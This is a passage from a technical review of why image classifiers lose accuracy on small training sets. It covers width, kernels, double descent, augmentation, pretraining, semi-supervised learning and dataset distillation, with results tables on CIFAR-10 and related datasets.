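Brigato and Iocchi conclude that low-complexity networks can be the better choice when data is scarce. They measure complexity mostly by the amount of arithmetic per image, which is highest for the ResNet-20. However, CNN-hc has more weights than the ResNet-20 and is more accurate.

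The three plain networks give a cleaner comparison. The widest is the most accurate at every CIFAR-10 subset size, and its lead over the narrowest grows from 2 percentage points at 100 images to 7.5 at 12,800. SVHN has an exception at 200 images, where the narrowest network scores 46.7% and the widest 44.8%.

Dropout, an alternative to shrinking the network, raised CNN-hc's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points at 100 images and by 3.9 points at 12,800. Without dropout, CNN-hc was still 3 points ahead of CNN-lc at 100 images.

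### An infinitely wide network

Arora and colleagues took width to its limit. As a network gets wider, each weight has to move less to fit the training images. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights, squared-error loss and very small steps, the weights hardly move at all, and training becomes equivalent to a kernel method. The similarity between images x and x′ is

Θ(x, x′) = average of Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w)·(∂f(x′)/∂w)

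where f is the network's output, the sum runs over all weights w, and the average is over random starting weights. Two images are similar if the same small changes to the weights move the network's output for both of them. For some architectures a computer can calculate this exactly, so the infinitely wide network never has to exist.

The kernel in their CIFAR-10 experiment corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network with 14 layers. The table gives its lead over the ResNet-34 and the number of gradient steps the ResNet took, calculated from the published settings.

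| Training images (per class) | Kernel's lead, accuracy points | ResNet-34's gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 0.7 | 160 |
| 40 (4) | 1.8 | 160 |
| 160 (16) | 2.2 | 160 |
| 320 (32) | 3.4 | 320 |
| 640 (64) | 1.0 | 640 |
| 1,280 (128) | −0.3 | 1,280 |

The infinitely wide network was ahead on the smallest subsets, where it should have done worst if more capacity meant worse overfitting. Its lead at 10 images is about the size of the uncertainty in the two averages, but its lead at 320 is far larger than the uncertainty.

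The ResNet was probably undertrained. On every subset of up to 160 images, it took one step per epoch for a total of 160 steps, with the default learning rate and weight decay. Some of the kernel's lead may therefore come from needing almost no tuning. Arora and colleagues also suggest that the kernel benefits from having no random starting weights, which add variance to a network's predictions. On 90 small datasets of ordinary measurements, with 10 to 5,000 examples each, an infinitely wide fully connected network averaged 81.95% accuracy, while finite networks with 512 units per layer averaged about 81%.

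Infinitely wide networks lose their advantage as the training set grows. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, their error is 6 to 8 points higher than that of finite versions of the same networks, because they act as kernels, which cannot learn new features. Even on small subsets, when Brigato and Iocchi repeated the experiment with CNN-hc, it beat the kernel by about 3 to 5 points at every size from 10 to 1,280 images.

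### When more images raise the error

Linear regression has one formula for when there are more examples than weights and another for when there are fewer, and together they show how extra data can do harm. Suppose there are d inputs and n examples, and the squares of the true weights sum to 1.

With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights overall. With as many examples as weights, only one set fits, and it reproduces the noise in every answer, even if that takes very large weights. With more examples than weights, no set fits exactly, and the noise starts to average out.

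The rule y = x₁ + 0.5·x₂ has true weights of 1 and 0.5. The first training example is (1, 0) with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 1 and 0, and their squared distance from the true weights is 0.25. The second example is (1, 0.1). Its correct answer is 1.05, but noise makes it 1.15. Only the weights 1 and 1.5 fit both examples, and their squared distance from the true weights is 1.0, four times as large. Because the second example nearly repeats the first, the noise of 0.1 can only be fitted through an input of 0.1, which makes the second weight wrong by 1. A third example, (0, 1) with the correct answer 0.5, brings the best-fitting weights to about 1.05 and 0.505, with a squared distance of 0.0025.

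Nakkiran gives approximate formulas for the average error, not counting the unavoidable noise in the test answers:

error ≈ (1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n)  for n < d

error ≈ σ²·d/(n − d)  for n > d

The first term is the part of the rule that cannot yet be determined from the examples, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The noise term grows without limit as n approaches d. The table gives both terms for Nakkiran's example, which has d = 1,000 weights and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

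| Training examples | Unrevealed part of the rule | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The error falls until there are 900 examples, then grows fivefold over the next 90. It returns to its 900-example level at about 1,053 examples. Nakkiran ran the regression 50 times at each size, and the measured errors closely followed the formulas. This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent. It also appears when the number of examples stays fixed and larger models are used.

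Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the idea to neural networks, where the number of weights is a poor guide to how many images a network can fit. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of images on which the procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this complexity, and data augmentation and wrong labels lower it. They hypothesized that raising it reduces test error when it is well above or well below the training-set size n, but may increase test error when the two are about equal.

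If test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training images, adding images moves the peak towards larger models, and a network that was well above that size can end up at the peak. For a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of widths at which doubling the training set did not improve test error, and another at which quadrupling it did not. Test error on CIFAR-10 mostly plateaued, but it clearly rose with more data in language translation, where some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

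The peak also depends on the labels. When ResNet-18s were trained for 4,000 epochs on correct labels, their test error had a plateau on CIFAR-10 and a peak on CIFAR-100 as width increased. Adding wrong labels turned the CIFAR-10 plateau into a peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the peak as smaller and easy to miss without added label noise. Bornschein and colleagues saw irregularities in their curves, most visibly for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, but not quite a spike.

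According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected with ordinary training practices such as early stopping, which may be why studies that scale up language models and vision transformers generally don't find it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades before its recent fame and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18. It explains that test error falls a second time because larger models can fit the training data about equally well and still be more compressible, so a model with more weights may in effect be simpler.

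Double descent is an unlikely cause of the steep falls in accuracy on CIFAR-10. A large ResNet can fit all 50,000 training images, so removing images takes it further from the threshold at which it can only just fit its training set. For a smaller network, a plateau could make accuracy hold steady as images are removed and then drop, which would look like a true threshold in the number of images. None of the CIFAR-10 curves in the earlier tables has such a flat stretch. Even with a tenth of the labels wrong, the ResNet-18 in the coreset survey gained accuracy at every increase in the number of images.

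### Too many layers

Making a network deeper can increase its test loss even when making it wider does not. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2,500 per class). At widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels, test loss fell with depth at first and then rose, while extra width at a fixed depth kept lowering it. These networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the rise was not caused by a failure to train the deep networks. Test loss also rose with depth on 5,000 images (500 per class), though each network was trained only once.

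Nichani and colleagues found the same U shape in infinitely wide networks trained on 250 planes and 250 trucks. To explain it, they analysed a simpler kernel, for convolutional networks without nonlinear steps. At zero depth, with pooling, this kernel compares only the average brightness of two images. At great depth, it compares them pixel by pixel and ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together. At depths in between, it groups nearby pixels, and the best depth is the one at which the size of the groups suits the images. In a test on MNIST zeros and ones with 10 training digits, repeated 20 times, test loss was lowest at about the depth where the kernel best matched the correct rule.

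The U shape does not conflict with the results of Arora and colleagues, whose deepest kernel, with 14 layers, was the best at every size. Fourteen layers may be too few to reach the bottom of the U. The U shape may also help explain why the ResNet-20 did poorly on small subsets, but the evidence is thin, since the best depth in these experiments could be more than 20 layers and nobody measured it at a few hundred images.

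### Whether capacity or data limits accuracy

A larger network can remove only the error that comes from the network being too small. The formula by Rosenfeld and colleagues adds a term for the number of images to a term for the number of weights, and the larger term shows whether too few images or too few weights is limiting accuracy.

The table applies the formula to two invented networks on a ten-class task. Both exponents are 0.5, there is no floor, and the bend constant η is 0.1. The size term is 0.02 for the small network and 0.002 for the large one, which has 100 times as many weights.

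| Training images (per class) | Small network, error % | Large network, error % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5,000) | 21.4 | 5.8 | 15.6 |
| 5,000 (500) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| 500 (50) | 48.9 | 38.1 | 10.8 |
| 50 (5) | 76.5 | 73.8 | 2.7 |

The small network's two terms are equal at 2,500 images. Above that, its size is the main limit, and below it, the lack of images is. The large network's terms are equal at 250,000 images, so the lack of images is its main limit throughout CIFAR-10's range. It therefore loses more accuracy than the small network when the training set shrinks from 50,000 images to 500, 32 points compared with 28. It is still more accurate at both training-set sizes, so its steeper curve doesn't mean it does worse with little data.

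The plain networks of Brigato and Iocchi follow this pattern, and the gap between the widest and the narrowest shrinks as images are removed. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (November 2026) may show what happens when size is no longer a limit. It compared two fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, one with 5.9 times as many weights as the other, under four combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. The larger network scored higher in only one of the four. With the best settings for each, chosen on validation images, the larger network scored 88.77% and the smaller one 88.52%. These are single runs, and the difference is well within the test set's sampling error of about 0.6 points.

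The formula cannot show whether small networks ever do better, because Rosenfeld and colleagues required that error never rise with model size. They noted, however, that on some datasets error starts to rise once the network is large enough. Their CIFAR-10 networks had from about 3,000 to 45 million weights.

Network size matters even less for a true threshold like the one Cagnetta and colleagues found in their hierarchical task, because their formula for the critical number of images does not include the network's width.

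### Why the studies disagree

Bornschein and colleagues, and Brigato and Iocchi, both compared a four-layer convolutional network with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 subsets. Bornschein and colleagues found that neither network clearly overtook the other as the training set grew. In Brigato and Iocchi's study, the four-layer network led by up to 10 percentage points on small subsets, then fell behind as the training set grew.

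Poor tuning is the most likely reason the ResNet-20 trailed CNN-hc by about 10 points at 400 and 800 images. Brigato and Iocchi trained the ResNet-20 with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001 at every training-set size, and the plain networks with a different optimiser, Adam. In the benchmark by Brigato, Barz and colleagues, a wide ResNet trained on 500 images scored 9 to 12 points lower with that same learning rate and weight decay than with tuned settings, so tuning alone might have closed most of the gap. Bornschein and colleagues chose a learning rate for each network at each size, and gave small subsets far more gradient steps. Poor settings also hide the benefit of width, which more than doubled in Brigato and Mougiakakou's search once they tuned weight decay as well as the learning rate.

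Augmentation also matters, and it helps the ResNet-20 more. It moved the point where the ResNet-20 overtook CNN-hc from roughly 10,000 images to 1,600.

Choosing the best epoch on the test set is less of a problem here because it probably favoured the networks that did worse. The kernel that Arora and colleagues tested has only one result per run, so only the ResNet-34 could benefit from the choice, and the kernel still had higher accuracy. Among Brigato and Iocchi's networks, the ResNet-20's accuracy probably fluctuates more from epoch to epoch at a learning rate of 0.1. If so, it gained the most from the choice, and its deficit on small subsets is, if anything, understated.

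The crossing curves do not refute the ranking hypothesis, because the networks fail its conditions. CNN-hc was not yet large enough for the hypothesis to apply, since it was still gaining from width and was 2.2 points ahead of the next narrower network at 12,800 images. The ResNet-20 was not well tuned. But conditions like these make the hypothesis hard to test, because anyone can attribute a crossing to poor tuning. A better test would tune both networks separately at every training set size and widen each one until accuracy stopped rising. The closest result to a counterexample comes from Hoiem and colleagues, who found that an ensemble of three pretrained ResNet-50s did better than one Wide ResNet-50 when trained on few CIFAR-100 images, but worse when trained on 40,000. However, an ensemble is not a single architecture.

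## How knowledge from outside the training images reduces the drop

Widening a network or tuning its settings adds no information beyond the labelled training images. Accuracy on small training sets rises much further when the classifier also uses information from the network's design, altered copies of the images, other image collections, or unlabelled images. A data multiplier measures the benefit of each source. It is the number of labelled images a plain classifier needs to reach a given accuracy, divided by the number a classifier with the extra information needs. A multiplier of 4 at every training-set size would shift the whole learning curve, including its steep region, to training sets a quarter as large.

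### Convolution and attention

In Nielsen's MNIST notes, a simple fully connected network scored 75.3% with 100 training images and a small convolutional network scored 86.5%. With 50,000 images, they scored 97.0% and 99.1%. The difference is usually explained by saying that convolution suits images. It has to arise during training, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, by setting some weights to zero and others equal.

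Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) showed in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a fully connected network under standard training starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Its random initial weights favour no direction, so shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way would leave its average accuracy unchanged. With plain gradient descent, the same is true of any rotation of the space of images.

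Their simplest example uses inputs with d values, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that value. A network with the rotation property can compare a new input with the training inputs only by multiplying matching values and adding the results. The total is zero unless both inputs have their non-zero value in the same place. After d/2 training examples, at least half of the places have never held a non-zero value. The network can only guess when a new input's non-zero value is in one of those places, so its error is at least 25%. For inputs as long as an MNIST image, d/2 is 392. A convolutional network that applies one weight at every place and adds up the results can learn the rule from a single example.

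In a second task, the label depends on whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. The number of examples a fully connected network needs here grows at least as fast as d², while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number. Li and colleagues also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled by whether the red or the green channel was stronger. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units. These tasks exaggerate the difference because convolution can express their rules very simply.

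Vision transformers have weaker built-in assumptions, because a plain one starts with little preference for relating neighbouring patches over distant ones. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) trained several transformers from scratch with the same recipe on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training sets in *A Case for Axis-Decoupled, Channel-Primary Vision Transformers without Auxiliary Modules*.

| Network | Weights, millions | CIFAR-10, accuracy % | CIFAR-100, accuracy % |
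|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (plain) | 5.5 | 94.0 | 73.7 |
| ViT-S (plain) | 21.7 | 95.1 | 74.0 |
| Swin-T (attention within small windows) | 27.5 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| CvT-13 (convolutions inside the attention step) | 20.1 | 96.7 | 83.4 |
| ADViT-S (convolutions, then attention between feature maps) | 16.8 | 97.2 | 83.6 |

The plain ViT-S is about as accurate as the ResNet-18 in the DeepCore baseline on CIFAR-10. It trails ADViT-S by 2 points on that dataset and by almost 10 on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. Quadrupling the plain transformer's weights closes only 0.3 points of the CIFAR-100 gap.

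Convolution accounts for only part of ADViT's lead. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of photographs, ViT-Ti scored 61.8%. A network with ADViT's convolutions but ordinary attention between patches scored 64.0%, and a complete ADViT of similar size scored 66.3%.

Transformers also do poorly when trained on small subsets. Roberts and colleagues trained a patch transformer on 1,000 MNIST images, and it scored 76.6%. That is ten points below Nielsen's convolutional network, which was trained on 100 images, although the two studies trained their networks differently. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) attributes the advantage of convolutional networks to their local connections and shared weights, and reports that transformers commonly outperform them when there is plenty of data.

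### Altered copies as extra images

Data augmentation adds the knowledge that some changes to an image don't change its label. Nielsen shifted each MNIST digit by one pixel horizontally and vertically and trained on the enlarged set. With 50 original images, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.4%. Without the shifts, the same network would need about 86 images to reach that accuracy, or 1.7 times as many. The shifts removed two-fifths of the mistakes at 100 images and a quarter of them at 50,000. With 10 images, the one-pixel shifts lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 55.3%, but shifts of up to two pixels raised it to about 60%.

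On CIFAR-10, Brigato and Iocchi trained the same networks with and without shifts and mirroring. The multipliers below come from interpolating between their results.

| Training images (per class) | ResNet-20, points gained | ResNet-20, multiplier | CNN-hc, points gained | CNN-hc, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10) | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 200 (20) | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 400 (40) | 6.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
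| 800 (80) | 8.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,600 (160) | 15.6 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 3,200 (320) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

Augmentation helps least when training images are scarcest. Shifting and mirroring ten cat images adds nothing about other breeds or poses. Because the benefit grows with the number of images, augmentation makes the accuracy curve steeper as well as higher. When the training set shrinks from 12,800 images to 100, the ResNet-20 loses 48 points of accuracy without augmentation and 58 with it.

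Hoiem and colleagues found that on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation on n images had about the same error as one trained without it on 1.8·n images. Their fitted curves give a multiplier of about 1.5 at 25 images per class and between 2.2 and 2.7 at 400, depending on whether the network was pretrained. The multiplier seems to rise with n on Places365 too, although they treat it as roughly constant.

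It eventually falls again. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, used CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, which left them 193,523 training images after cleaning. They trained a ResNet-18 for 60,000 gradient steps at every training-set size. If f_ref(n) is the accuracy without augmentation and f_aug(n) the accuracy with it, the number of extra images that augmentation is worth is

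f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(n)) − n

The inverse function f_ref⁻¹ gives the number of unaltered images needed for a given accuracy. The table shows the multiplier at 48,000 images. In the first column, one altered copy replaces each image throughout training. In the second, each epoch uses a newly altered copy of each image.

| Augmentation | One fixed copy | New copy each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.99 | 1.88 |
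| Shifts | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| Mirroring and shifts | 0.99 | 3.79 |
| Upside-down flips | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| TrivialAug (random choice from 14 changes) | 0.72 | 2.12 |
| Colour changes | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first column shows how realistic the copies are. A mirrored photograph is as good as the original, while one altered by TrivialAug is worth about 0.7 of an original. The variety that TrivialAug adds can make up for this lower realism when real images are scarce. With TrivialAug on top of mirroring and shifts, 50,000 images performed like 150,000. But its benefit faded fastest as real images were added, whereas mirroring still helps at up to 350,000 images, according to the fitted curves.

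Augmentation also helps in ways other than teaching the network to ignore a change. Geiping and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on mirrored copies with networks designed to give the same answer whether or not an image is mirrored. The ordinary network did better at small and medium training-set sizes, and the others caught up only with many images. Random copies keep the gradients noisy late in training, which appears to steer the weights away from narrow minima.

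### Pretraining

Pretraining gives a model features learned from other images, whereas augmentation only varies the training images. According to Hoiem and colleagues' fitted curves for CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch needs about 11,000 images to match one pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 2,500 (25 per class), or 4.4 times as many. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch needs about 8 times as many as its pretrained counterpart.

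They also compared ways to pretrain the ResNet-50. One of these, MoCo, trains a network on ImageNet without labels to recognise when two altered copies come from the same image.

| Pretraining | Error % at 2,500 images (25 per class) | Error % at 40,000 images (400 per class) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 27.7 |
| Places365 with labels | 45.2 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo) | 43.0 | 18.7 |
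| ImageNet with labels | 35.8 | 18.3 |

The source of outside knowledge matters most with few training images, where pretraining on ImageNet with its labels beats pretraining on the same images without them by 7 points. With few training images, retraining only the last layer also works nearly as well as retraining the whole network. At 2,500 images, a pretrained ResNet-18 with only its last layer retrained had an error of 45.6%, two points higher than with the whole network retrained. At 40,000 images, its error was almost 14 points higher.

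Features learned from photographs help less with handwriting. Nielsen passed MNIST digits through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a small classifier to its features. This reached 83.0% accuracy with 100 images, better than the fully connected network on raw pixels but worse than the convolutional network trained on digits alone. Less systematic attempts reached roughly 90%, so part of the shortfall came from the classifier.

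Recent pretrained networks have much further reduced the number of CIFAR-10 images needed for a given accuracy. In *MC-RFM* (2026), a study of adapting pretrained networks to new tasks, one network scored about 62% with 10 images (1 per class) and about 94% with 160 (16 per class). The ResNet-34 that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch scored 14.6% and 28.3% at those sizes. DeepCore's ResNet-18 needs about 30,000 images to reach 94%, nearly 200 times as many as the pretrained network. The pretrained network's accuracy still rises steeply between 10 and 160 images, by an average of 8 points per doubling, but this steep part now covers about the same numbers of images as MNIST's. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pretrained network, and another in the same study scored only about 40% with 10 images.

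Pretraining helps less near the full training set. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) compared versions of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on all of CIFAR-10. The pretrained version scored 97.4%, and the one trained from scratch scored 92.0% after 20 epochs and 94.1% after 100. In *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* (2026), training from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 matched the best of several pretraining methods. The largest pretrained models still improve accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a linear classifier on the frozen features of a 7-billion-weight network trained without labels. That is about 40 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 440 for the ResNet-18.

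The n on these curves excludes pretraining images, which make up most of the data. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then given 10 CIFAR-10 images has learned from 1.28 million other photographs, many of them labelled as breeds of dog or kinds of truck. The pretraining images may include CIFAR-10's own, since CIFAR-10 and the largest pretraining collections both came from the web. CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, so Geiping and colleagues deleted every CIFAR-10 image from it before training.

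A network trained on a test photograph without its label cannot have memorized the answer, but its features may fit that photograph better than a new one, which would make its measured accuracy too high. Some developers check for this. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions that the images used to train one model, Web-SSL, came from a pool whose builders had removed copies of benchmark images. Without such a check, a CIFAR-10 result from only a few training images is hard to trust.

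### Unlabelled images

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones from the same source. The training-set size n here includes only the labelled images, although the network trains on nearly all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

The best-known method comes from *FixMatch* (2020). For each unlabelled image, the network first classifies a lightly altered copy, shifted and perhaps mirrored. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, training treats that class as the correct label for a second, heavily altered copy of the same image. If no class reaches 0.95, the image is ignored for that step. The loss to minimise is

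loss on labelled images + average over unlabelled images of [p ≥ 0.95] · (−log q)

where p is the highest probability for the light copy, q is the probability of the same class for the heavy copy, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each batch has 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.

*An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues, 2022) compares the same wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with labelled images alone and with FixMatch. The last column gives the original results, from runs that processed about 12 times as many images.

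| Labelled images (per class) | Labelled images only, accuracy % | FixMatch, shorter runs | FixMatch, original runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (4) | 36.8 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| 250 (25) | 59.9 | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| 4,000 (400) | 87.4 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| 45,000 (4,500) | 96.5 | – | – |

Cutting the labels from 4,000 to 40 lowers the network's accuracy by 51 points without the unlabelled images and by 11 points with them. Interpolating in the second column gives a multiplier of roughly 70 at both 40 and 250 labels, and about 7 at 4,000. *SelfMatch* (2021) pretrained the network on the unlabelled images before applying FixMatch and reached 93.2% with 40 labels, compared with the 95.9% it reports for full supervision.

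The steep fall on SVHN disappears too. FixMatch has an error of 4.0% with 40 labels and 2.3% with 1,000, while Brigato and Iocchi's networks, trained on 100 labelled images and no unlabelled ones, misclassified about two-thirds of the test images. Since 40 labels are enough for naming the digits, any true threshold on SVHN would have to be in the number of images needed to learn features, and those images can be unlabelled. The fall remains on CIFAR-100, where FixMatch's accuracy is 77% with 10,000 labels, 72% with 2,500 and 51% with 400. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) compares several newer methods on CIFAR-100 with one, two and four labels per class.

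The main danger is that the network confidently mislabels an image and then trains on that label, which reinforces the mistake. With few true labels, there is little to correct it. The accuracy of the shorter FixMatch runs had a standard deviation of 6.7 points at 40 labels, compared with 0.6 at 250. In principle, this feedback could create a real threshold below which runs get stuck instead of improving by training on their own guesses.

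The *FixMatch* experiments with 10 labelled images (1 per class) only partly support such a threshold. Four random sets of 10 images, each used for four runs, gave accuracies from 48.6% to 85.3%. The researchers then used networks trained on all the labels to rank the training images by how typical they were of their class. Median accuracy was 78% with ten highly typical images and 65% with ten from the middle of the ranking. With ten outliers, accuracy was 10%, which is chance.

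Some of the reported label counts are also too low. Martí i Rabadán and colleagues held back 5,000 labelled images to choose settings and decide when to stop, so their "40 labels" result relied on 5,040. The method doesn't reduce the number of images needed, so it doesn't help someone who has only 250 photographs in total.

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that networks pretrained on millions of images still improve with unlabelled images from the task, but need a method designed for pretrained networks. The paper's method combines the predictions of several such networks and retrains only a small part of the weights.

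### Chosen and synthesised training sets

Nielsen asked at the end of the MNIST notes whether some small training sets, chosen or artificially made, would teach a network far better than random ones. Artificially made images help far more than chosen real ones, which give only a modest gain when the network sees nothing else. The best selection method in the DeepCore comparison added 6 points at 500 CIFAR-10 images.

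Dataset distillation starts with a few images and adjusts their pixel values step by step until the images have much the same effect on a network as the full training set, for instance by producing similar features. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports the accuracy of networks trained on such images. The small convolutional network appears twice because the tests used two set-ups. The second column repeats the earlier distillation work's baseline for randomly chosen real images.

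| Training images (per class) | Random real images, accuracy % | Synthesised, small network, first set-up | Synthesised, small network, second set-up | Synthesised, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 14.4 | 37.4 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| 100 (10) | 26.0 | 61.4 | 72.2 | 66.2 |
| 500 (50) | 43.4 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 85.1 |

Other recent methods give similar results. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (2026) reaches 49.9% with 10 images, and *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) reaches 78.1% with 500, compared with 84.8% for the same network trained on the whole dataset. Cutting CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images to 500 lowers that network's accuracy by about 7 points if the 500 are synthesised and about 41 if they are random photographs.

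Like selection, synthesis requires the full labelled set, so it doesn't help someone who has only 500 photographs. But the ResNet-18 trained on 500 synthesised images scored 48 points higher than DeepCore's ResNet-18 trained on 500 random photographs, so a training set of 500 images doesn't have to cause the steep fall in accuracy seen with random photographs.
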